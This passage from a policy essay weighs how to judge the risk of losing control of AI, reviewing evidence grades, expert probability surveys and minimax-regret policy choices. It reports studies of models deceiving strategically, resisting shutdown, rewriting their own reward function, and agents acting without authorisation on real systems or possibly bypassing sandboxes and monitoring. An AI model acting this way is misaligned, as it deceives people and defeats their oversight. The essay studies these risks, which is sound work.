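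1. Three of the authors separately rated each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the study measures the property and not something else, such as memorised text. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether its results carry over to real use. Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and a majority vote settled disagreements.
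2. A study with any "insufficient" rating counted as speculative. If most of its ratings were "caution", it made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what it had found. If most were "reasonable", the label was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".
3. They combined the studies of each property into one verdict. A property was speculative if the evidence conflicted and neither side was clearly ahead.

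Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all.

| Property of an AI system | Assessments for, against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: plans and acts without supervision | 3, 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: makes and maintains copies of itself | 1, 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralization: pursues a goal that worked in training but not afterwards | 1, 0 | Weakly plausible |
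| Persuasion: changes people's minds | 2, 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploits flaws in the reward used in training | 2, 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resists shutdown | 2, 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knows what it is and what situation it is in | 3, 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception: creates false beliefs to achieve some end | 6, 1 | Weakly plausible |

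No study received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. Strategic deception has the broadest evidence, but most experimenters told the model to pursue a deceptive goal or pushed it strongly towards one. A study of self-preservation gave 16 models scenarios in which they could preserve their goals only by acting harmfully, so they may simply have been solving the problem they were given. The evidence on reward hacking includes models that practised on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of these models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so less than 1 per cent of the time, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour.

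Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible". They stress that this label describes the available evidence, is "not a probability estimate", and does not mean the risk is unlikely. They cite other risk researchers who define plausibility as a combination of likelihood and background knowledge, but they leave likelihood out because they think a judgment about the quality of a study is easier to defend than an exact probability.

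Reading these verdicts as a ranking of scenarios would lead to a contradiction. The threat models treat the eight properties as necessary for loss of control, and a scenario can't be more plausible than something it requires. Loss of control should then rank no higher than situational awareness, which is "weakly implausible", yet the overall label reflects the strongest verdicts. Uuk and colleagues avoid this contradiction because they do not combine the eight verdicts into an estimate for loss of control.

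Further research can also lower a property's grade. Goal misgeneralization is rated "weakly plausible" on the basis of one study, although Uuk and colleagues suspect that the behaviour in it may have been random or inconsistent. Autonomous replication has two studies with better ratings, but their results conflict, so it is rated only "speculative". A panel that required at least "weakly plausible" would keep goal misgeneralization and drop autonomous replication.

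The grades also depend on how strictly the raters score. With stricter scoring, situational awareness becomes "highly implausible", and with more generous scoring it could become "weakly plausible". The three raters scored the studies separately, but they shared an AI-generated list of possible weaknesses in each study. Uuk and colleagues publish their scoring rules so that others can change them and recalculate the results.

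### Why thin evidence is different from low probability

Suppose a test finds signs of deception in a model, and that it would do so 60 per cent of the time if the model were deceptive and 50 per cent of the time if it were not. An analyst who had thought deception 20 per cent likely should now put it at 23 per cent, and one who had started at 60 per cent should now put it at 64. The evidence is equally weak for both analysts, yet their probabilities are far apart. Strong evidence can also support a low probability. For example, astronomers know the orbits of the largest nearby asteroids well enough to be confident that one is very unlikely to hit Earth this century.

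When a panel uses evidence grades as a plausibility cutoff, the grade it requires can change which policy minimax regret selects. Suppose the harm in scenario C is loss of control. If the government's analysts admit only "highly plausible" scenarios, they exclude C and minimax regret selects light rules. If they also admit "weakly plausible" scenarios, they include C and minimax regret selects heavy rules. The analysts can grade the studies without estimating a probability, but the grades do not show that the excluded scenarios, taken together, are improbable. To defend light rules, the analysts would need a separate judgment of likelihood.

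Evidence grades also count against dangers that nobody can safely test. A fully realistic test of autonomous replication would let a system try to escape, acquire money and computing power, and evade the people looking for it, so responsible researchers stop well short of one. Uuk and colleagues accept that high external validity may therefore be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous properties, however real the danger is.

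The scoring rules penalize a study when safety limits its external validity. A study needs two "reasonable" ratings out of three to be labeled "highly plausible", so if safety prevents a "reasonable" rating for external validity, the other two ratings must both be "reasonable". Only one of the 25 assessments achieved this, and it found evidence against situational awareness. If the safe version of a test is so artificial that its external validity is "insufficient", the study counts as speculative no matter how good it is otherwise.

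Reactor engineers could avoid this problem by counting the failures of pumps and valves, which didn't require causing a meltdown. AI researchers have begun to do something similar. One of the two replication studies tested separate skills that a model would need to copy itself, and found that current models fell short. But Uuk and colleagues see a substantial gap between completing such tasks and replicating under realistic conditions. Nobody has an equivalent of a fault tree to combine results on separate skills into a probability of replication.

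OpenAI's measurability criterion has a similar bias. If two dangers were equally likely and equally severe but only one had a good test, the company would track only that one. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to adjust the evidence they expect to the type of risk, since loss of control has a more complicated causal structure than many other dangers and may therefore always look less well supported. This seems right, but following it gives regulators considerable discretion, because they have to decide how much weaker the evidence may be.

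### How quickly these judgments age

Uuk and colleagues published in October 2026 but stopped searching for studies in August 2025, and the studies tested models available up to mid-2025. They describe those models as a generation behind the most capable ones and warn that weak plausibility at one level of capability does not limit plausibility at a higher level.

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had acted without authorisation on real systems. *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* (The Business Times) adds that OpenAI released six reports of unexpected behaviour in September 2026. The earliest case dated from October 2025, so all six are too recent to have affected the grades. OpenAI cautioned that they do not show how often its models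 misbehave. Some of the cases took place on the open internet rather than in a staged test, which helps with external validity. But at least one arose during the training of an unreleased model, and six cases provide little basis for a probability.

A panel that fixed its list in mid-2025 and admitted only "highly plausible" properties would have left out all eight. With "weakly plausible" as the minimum, it would have left out only autonomous replication and situational awareness. It is unclear whether the newer cases would change those two verdicts, because an unauthorised action does not by itself show which property caused it. The cases might not even have qualified for grading, because Uuk and colleagues mostly excluded blog posts, studies of a single model and studies that gave too few details, and a company's account of an incident may fall into all three categories.

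OpenAI's 2025 criteria did better in one respect. Although OpenAI left long-range autonomy untracked, it warned in advance, in the entry on cybersecurity, that a model with both advanced cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, making every other risk harder to control.

The 2025 framework covered the period before release less well. It required safeguards during development only for models at its highest capability level, called Critical, and for some large-scale internal uses. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and other use of models with tools, and said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. A scenario list can have the same gap. If every version of C on the government's list begins with the release of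 a finished model, a minimax-regret analysis will not count the benefit of a policy that prevents accidents during training.

OpenAI had not finished this revision by the end of September. Its *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still applied the existing framework. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

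Findings that a model lacks a capability go out of date faster than findings that it has one. If a model can already write convincing propaganda, its more capable successors probably can too, whereas failing a test of situational awareness reveals much less about its successors. (Propensities are different, because developers may train a bad habit out of later models.) Three of the five assessments that counted against a property concerned situational awareness, so the verdict on that property may be the first to need revision. In the climate debate, new data made the highest emissions path less credible, but Uuk and colleagues report that several of their properties are moving towards greater capability. A panel that excludes a scenario because current systems can't bring it about should therefore set a date when the exclusion expires, or name a test result that would end it.

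OpenAI uses a more cautious rule for risks it already tracks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It tightened its precautions without waiting for proof, and 25 days later it concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI therefore treats incomplete evidence as a reason for caution in a tracked category, but as a reason not to start tracking a new one. The more cautious rule never applies to autonomous replication. However, OpenAI could not apply that rule to every scenario, because nobody can rule out the sleeping machine of scenario D either.

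### How demanding a screen should be

The main argument for screening, from Uuk and colleagues, is that a society would use up all its resources if it tried to guard against every imaginable risk. Regulators have few staff, and a person with a chatbot can produce a hundred new disaster stories in an afternoon. Reviewing those stories leaves regulators less time for risks with better evidence.

A demanding screen also makes decisions easier to check. If a company publishes a test and a threshold, outsiders can ask whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the company acted on every worry its staff could not test, its decisions would depend on which staff were most anxious or influential.

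Critics reply that a strict screen covers only risks that are easy to measure. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers, so it leaves out any threat that nobody has described or learned to measure. thezvi also criticises OpenAI for removing persuasion, which it no longer lists even as a research subject under the framework, and argues that developers have to track risks long before they become problems. A test may take years to develop, so if a company waits for one before taking a risk seriously, the capability may arrive first.

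Much of this disagreement goes away when the screen is used only to decide what to study, because research can be cheap enough for a regulator to spend a little on many risks. OpenAI's second group serves this purpose, and Uuk and colleagues likewise treat weak evidence as a reason to seek better evidence through independent assessments and incident reports. Minimax regret doesn't allow such gradations, because a scenario is either on the list or off it. A regulator could therefore reasonably spend little on studying a poorly supported risk and still keep it on the list of scenarios used to choose a policy.

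Analysts can also use the payoffs in the worked example to estimate how much to spend on research. Suppose they put the probability of C at 6 per cent, which makes light rules the best choice on average, with an expected regret of 3.3. If they could find out whether C would happen before choosing a policy, they could always pick the best one and avoid that regret, so that information would be worth up to 3.3 units. For a scenario with the same regrets and a probability of one in a million, it would be worth at most 0.000055 units, and even a thousand such scenarios would justify very little research. To rank scenarios for study this way, regulators need at least a rough probability for each, which an evidence grade does not provide.

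## AI forecasts as limits on a scenario's probability

Evidence grades contain no probabilities, but many forecasters have published probabilities of severe harm from AI. The government in the worked example could use one of these as its upper limit on the probability of scenario C, fast and harmful progress. On the scenario measure, minimax regret then selects light rules if the limit is below about 7 per cent, staged rules if it is between 7 and 50 per cent, and heavy rules if it is above 50 per cent. Published estimates fall in all three ranges. The payoffs that produce these switch points are invented, so the results show how the choice of forecaster affects the analysis but not which real policy is best.

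### What recent surveys asked and found

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its survey of May and June 2026, which asked about an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within a five-year period. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 5 per cent chance by 2050 and a 10 per cent chance by 2100. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the figures are 1 and 2 per cent.

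*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's anonymous reasons. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion within five years. Assuming organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the experts gave such an outcome an average probability of 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6 per cent for races between developers or states.

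Two smaller surveys followed in the autumn of 2026. In October the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that all of them had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or more. In November the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors answered between 60 and 80 per cent, some respondents called the risk low, and others said nobody knows enough to give a figure.

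Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey, of 2,778 AI researchers, in October 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It included a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no end date. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers running from 0 to 70 per cent. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience of an event at Harvard answered almost the same question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent.

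| Forecasters | Event | Estimate | Choice if used as the limit on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2050 | 5% | Light |
| Same panel, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | Staged |
| Grace and colleagues, median | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% | Light |
| Same researchers, mean | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 16.2% | Staged |
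| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost, within five years | 21.5% | Staged |
| Harvard audience, mean | Extinction or disempowerment | 50.5% | Heavy |
| Three Nordic mathematicians | Extinction or lasting loss of control, by 2050 | 60–80% | Heavy |

An official who can choose the panel can therefore choose any of the three policies and cite a published survey to support it. The disagreement is also old. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on a forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. In its 2024 report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group gave an existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20 per cent chance and the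 sceptical group gave it 0.12 per cent.

### Medians, means and outliers

The first two rows for the 2023 researchers come from the same answers, so how analysts combine forecasts can matter as much as whom they ask. If the government accepts every forecaster's answer, the limit is the highest one. Some researchers answered 100 per cent, so C has no effective limit and the government chooses heavy rules, as it would under ordinary minimax regret.

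If the analysts drop the highest and lowest 5 per cent of answers, the limit falls only to 70 per cent, which still selects heavy rules. Keeping only the middle half would lower it much further. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the middle half of answers ran from 1 to 25 per cent, and a limit of 25 per cent selects staged rules. Dropping the lowest answers has no effect on an upper limit. The trimming rule is itself a plausibility cutoff, applied to forecasters instead of scenarios.

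The median of 5 per cent selects light rules, but it is an odd choice for an upper limit because about half the researchers gave an answer at least that high. It would also still be 5 per cent if everyone above it had said 100 per cent. The mean is a better summary for a government that wants to give each researcher equal weight, because expected regret rises in proportion to the probability of C. At the mean of 16.2 per cent, staged rules have the lowest expected regret. But a government that is willing to average the forecasts has a single probability and can maximize expected value, so it has little need for minimax regret.

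The wording of the question can also move a median across the switch point. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the organisation behind the 2023 survey, says that four versions of the question all produced medians of 5 per cent except one, which produced 10. That version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is a narrower event than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, so it cannot be more probable. Different researchers answered different versions, as in the Istanbul experiment, and once again the more specific story received the higher figure. (The same survey produced much larger wording effects for dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that two descriptions of human-level AI gave medians more than 69 years apart. A date of arrival is not an estimate of harm, though, and cannot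 serve as a limit on C.)

The median may have risen since 2023. The December 2024 survey had a median of 10 per cent, so a government that used the median as its limit would have moved from light to staged rules by replacing one survey with the next. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, gives about the same figure for AI Impacts' surveys. He describes it as the chance that AI "kills us all", whereas the 2023 question and the survey Hanania cites also included disempowerment.

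AI systems agree much more closely. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 per cent of their estimates ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, with a median of 10. Almost any way of combining these estimates selects staged rules. More expensive models gave higher figures. A typical model gave 7.0 per cent at the cheapest end, which is almost exactly the switch point, and 13.2 per cent at the most expensive end. But the models probably agree because they learned from the same published opinions. 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. A government that added the models to a human panel would count some of the human answers twice.

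### Matching the forecast to the scenario

A forecast can limit the probability of C only if it concerns the same event as C. The experts who gave 5 and 10 per cent for a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity also estimated the probability of a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 and the public at 35. If the government used 62 per cent as its limit on C, the analysis would favour heavy rules, but it would be combining the probability of the smaller event with payoffs invented for a much worse one.

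A smaller event needs its own payoffs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that light, staged and heavy rules score −12, −8 and −5 in this milder version of C, so their regrets are 7, 3 and 0. Light rules are then best until the limit reaches 3/7, or about 43 per cent, and staged rules are best above that. Staged rules are now best under the experts' and superforecasters' figures, light rules are best under the public's, and heavy rules are not best under any limit.

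For extinction, the opposite adjustment matters, which is to make the payoffs in C worse. A reader commenting on Hanania's article argues that a 2 per cent chance and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for much the same policy, a determined effort to reduce the risk. In the worked example, however, light rules are best at 2 per cent and staged rules at 17 per cent. If every payoff in C were a hundred times worse, light rules would be best only below about 0.07 per cent, staged rules from there up to 0.4 per cent, and heavy rules above that. The reader would then be right, because both chances would lead to heavy rules, as would the researchers' median and mean. The sceptical group's 0.12 per cent would lead to staged rules, so the choice of panel could still matter.

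Many forecasts are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's 10 per cent is the chance of harm if progress is rapid, while C requires both rapid progress and harm. The probability of C is therefore 10 per cent multiplied by the chance of rapid progress, and it exceeds the switch point only if that chance is above about 70 per cent. The 2 per cent for a world of slow progress belongs to a slow and harmful scenario, which is missing from the government's list.

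Forecasts that are conditional on policy are harder to use. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from current and former AI company staff. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that gives a 75 per cent chance of irreversible loss of control if AI development goes ahead at full speed. Both figures assume something close to light rules, so they cannot be used as the probability of catastrophe under heavy rules, which the comparison also requires.

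Another of Hanania's readers points out that forecasts with no stated policy can err in the other direction, because some forecasters may be assuming that governments will act. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 10 per cent under light rules and 1 per cent under strict ones, and considers each equally likely. She will answer 5.5 per cent, and the government will choose light rules because that is below the switch point, although her 10 per cent estimate for light rules is above it. Saeri and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about two policies separately. Their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without new safeguards, and five risks stayed above 10 per cent with "pragmatic mitigations".

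A forecast's end date also matters. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was greater than 10 per cent. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade". If the chance were exactly 10 per cent over ten years, and the same each month, it would be about 4 per cent over the first four years, which is on the other side of the switch point. The monthly chance might well rise as AI improves, which would make the four-year figure lower still. "Greater than 10 per cent" is also a lower limit, so it gives the government a reason to reject light rules but places no upper limit on C.

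### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) describes three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count similar past events, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from a tested theory. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, because there is no suitable class of past events and no tested theory. The third way is subjective judgment, which they think carries no special authority when it comes from an expert.

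Forecasters with good track records do not solve the problem, in their view, because skill at predicting elections or next year's prices may not carry over to unprecedented events. A record of ordinary forecasts is also little help in detecting whether someone exaggerates rare risks. If a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to events that really have a 0.1 per cent chance, a standard test at the 5 per cent level would reject her figure only after about 300 resolved questions with no event among them, and nobody has that many about AI catastrophes.

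Others share parts of this view. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there is not even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes once AI systems design their own successors. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A 10 per cent estimate of extinction within a decade is hard to falsify, because ten years of survival would be only weak evidence against it.

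Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they favour measures that reduce uncertainty, such as incident reporting, and resilience, which means strengthening society's defences against harm, for example in cybersecurity. They are sceptical of restricting powerful AI to a few developers.

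In regret terms, they are looking for an option that makes the choice depend less on the disputed probability. Suppose the government could adopt a resilience programme with invented payoffs of 9 in A, 11 in B and −15 in C. Its regrets are 1, 1 and 10, so its largest expected regret is 1 + 9c when C has a limit of c. This is lower than for any of the other three options at every limit between about 2 and 89 per cent, a range that includes nearly every estimate in the table. If such a programme exists, the government can choose it without settling most of the argument over forecasts.

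Whether it exists depends on what the harm would be. If better defences left the payoff in C at −50, the programme would never be the minimax-regret choice, whatever the limit. People who expect a loss of control over highly capable AI tend to think the second figure is more accurate, while people who expect ordinary accidents and misuse prefer the first. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice replaces a judgment about how likely a catastrophe is with one about how well defences would work against it. The effectiveness of defences is often easier to study, but for an unprecedented catastrophe it is still partly a guess.

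Their criticism also applies more strongly to using a forecast to cap C's probability than to using it to keep C on the list. A median of 5 per cent is poor grounds for claiming that C has less than a 7 per cent chance, but a scenario that many researchers take seriously is hard to dismiss as absurd.

### The case for stating rough probabilities

People will rely on a probability even if nobody states one, as Schneider warned the climate scenario writers in 2001. Describing the probability in words doesn't solve the problem, since British nuclear specialists could not agree on how improbable "not credible" was. If an official calls C "remote", nobody can tell whether that means 6 per cent or one in a million. In the worked example, critics who ask how much more likely C would have to be get a different answer depending on which is meant.

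In an online forum discussion of decision methods for deep uncertainty, one commenter argued that people confuse a best estimate with how far further research might move it, and that someone can state the two separately. Listeners might mistake a figure such as 50 per cent for knowledge, the commenter said, but better communication can fix that. Another commenter replied that the figure itself is often unjustified, because two careful analysts could make slightly different but equally reasonable assumptions and reach opposite conclusions. This commenter thought it more honest to report a range.

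Both have a point, and which matters more depends on how much regret a wrong estimate could add. If one analyst estimates 6 per cent and another 8, they recommend different policies, but following the wrong one adds less than half a unit of expected regret. Spurious precision therefore does little damage near a switch point. If honest ranges run from 1 to 60 per cent, a best estimate of 6 conceals a disagreement that could add far more regret. A government can publish both a rough figure and the range, and explain why it is acting on one of them.

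Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an open-ended survey in which researchers wrote mostly about more immediate and social concerns. This is good evidence that many of them have other priorities, but not that they consider extinction improbable. Similarly, excluding from the average the Nordic researchers who declined to give a number assumes that they would have answered like the others. Dominitz and Manski found the same assumption about non-respondents hard to believe in election polls.

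### Planning without a forecast

Advocates of deep-uncertainty methods want AI policy organisations to depend less on forecasts. One proposal would apply Robust Decision Making to a shared computer model of AI development and international politics, using tens of thousands of simulated futures. Planners would then agree on signposts, which are observable events that trigger a prepared change. A signpost for scenario C might be a serious accident during the testing of a new model, after which staged rules would automatically replace light ones.

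This would make the first choice less final, but its supporters acknowledge that it has limits. A signpost must give few false alarms and still appear early enough to leave time to respond, and AI companies or governments may keep the relevant information secret. Someone also has to choose what the model contains. If several organisations share a model that omits a danger, they will all be unprepared for it.

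In the forum discussion, a commenter objected that minimizing regret is as averse to unknown probabilities as a rule can be, and so may give up enormous benefits or neglect bad outcomes that are far more likely than the worst one. Analysts could leave out the most improbable worst cases and minimize only "plausible" regret, but the commenter thought this would also be arbitrary and did not know how anyone would assess plausibility. The author who had recommended the methods accepted the objection and replied that concentrating on wildly unrealistic cases would be counterproductive. The author added that researchers have methods for selecting scenarios, that experts could write them by hand, as they do for climate change, and that the people affected could also help to decide.

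The reply is reasonable as advice about procedure, but it does not answer the charge of arbitrariness. Climate experts wrote their scenarios by hand and then spent years arguing about whether RCP8.5 was plausible. Inviting the people affected makes the choice more legitimate, but it also makes the result depend on who attends, just as a forecast depends on which forecasters are asked. The commenter preferred the more modest rule of rejecting only options that do worse than some alternative under every admissible set of probabilities. This excludes heavy rules when C is limited to 10 per cent, but it excludes nothing when C has no limit, as the commenter suspected might happen. The modest rule therefore depends on a forecast almost as much as minimax regret does.

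### What an analysis has to disclose

Ziosi and colleagues list the likelihood and severity of harm among the unsolved problems of AI risk management, but they leave out how organisations should record and report their judgments, to keep the study manageable. The worked example suggests that a record would need the five items below, each of which can change the recommendation without any visible change in the calculation. The entries assume that a government has chosen staged rules after limiting C to 10 per cent.

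| Item | Entry for the worked example |
|---|---|
| Excluded scenarios | Scenario D, in which heavy rules awaken a dormant machine; slow progress with severe harm |
| Reason for each exclusion | D has no known mechanism; the experts gave severe harm only a 2% chance by 2100 if progress is slow |
| Limit used | C at most 10%: the median expert's forecast that over 10% of people die by 2100, given rapid progress |
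| Values at which the choice changes | 7% and 50%, using the invented payoffs and the scenario measure of regret |
| Date of the judgment | Experts answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026 |

This record shows several weaknesses in the limit. The limit is only 3 percentage points above the switch to light rules, and it is a median, so many of the experts gave higher figures. It also applies only if rapid progress is certain. A reader who gives rapid progress a 60 per cent chance can reduce the limit to 6 per cent, which favours light rules. A reader who prefers the distribution measure, where the first switch comes at 14 per cent, would choose light rules even with the government's own figure.

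The first two entries show that the government applied two standards. It excluded D for lack of a mechanism, but excluded slow and harmful progress because it seemed improbable. Readers can ask what would happen if the second scenario were restored with its own 2 per cent limit, and whether the government excluded any scenario favouring heavy rules for a reason that would also have excluded one favouring light rules. They could ask neither question if the government published only the scenarios it kept.

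Readers can easily overlook a forecast's date, because a probability looks the same however old it is. The experts finished answering a month before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and some of them might now give a higher figure. Researchers and journalists were still quoting the 2023 median of 5 per cent three years later, when the models the respondents knew were long out of date. If a government states when it will repeat the survey, or which event would make it do so sooner, readers can tell whether its limit still applies.
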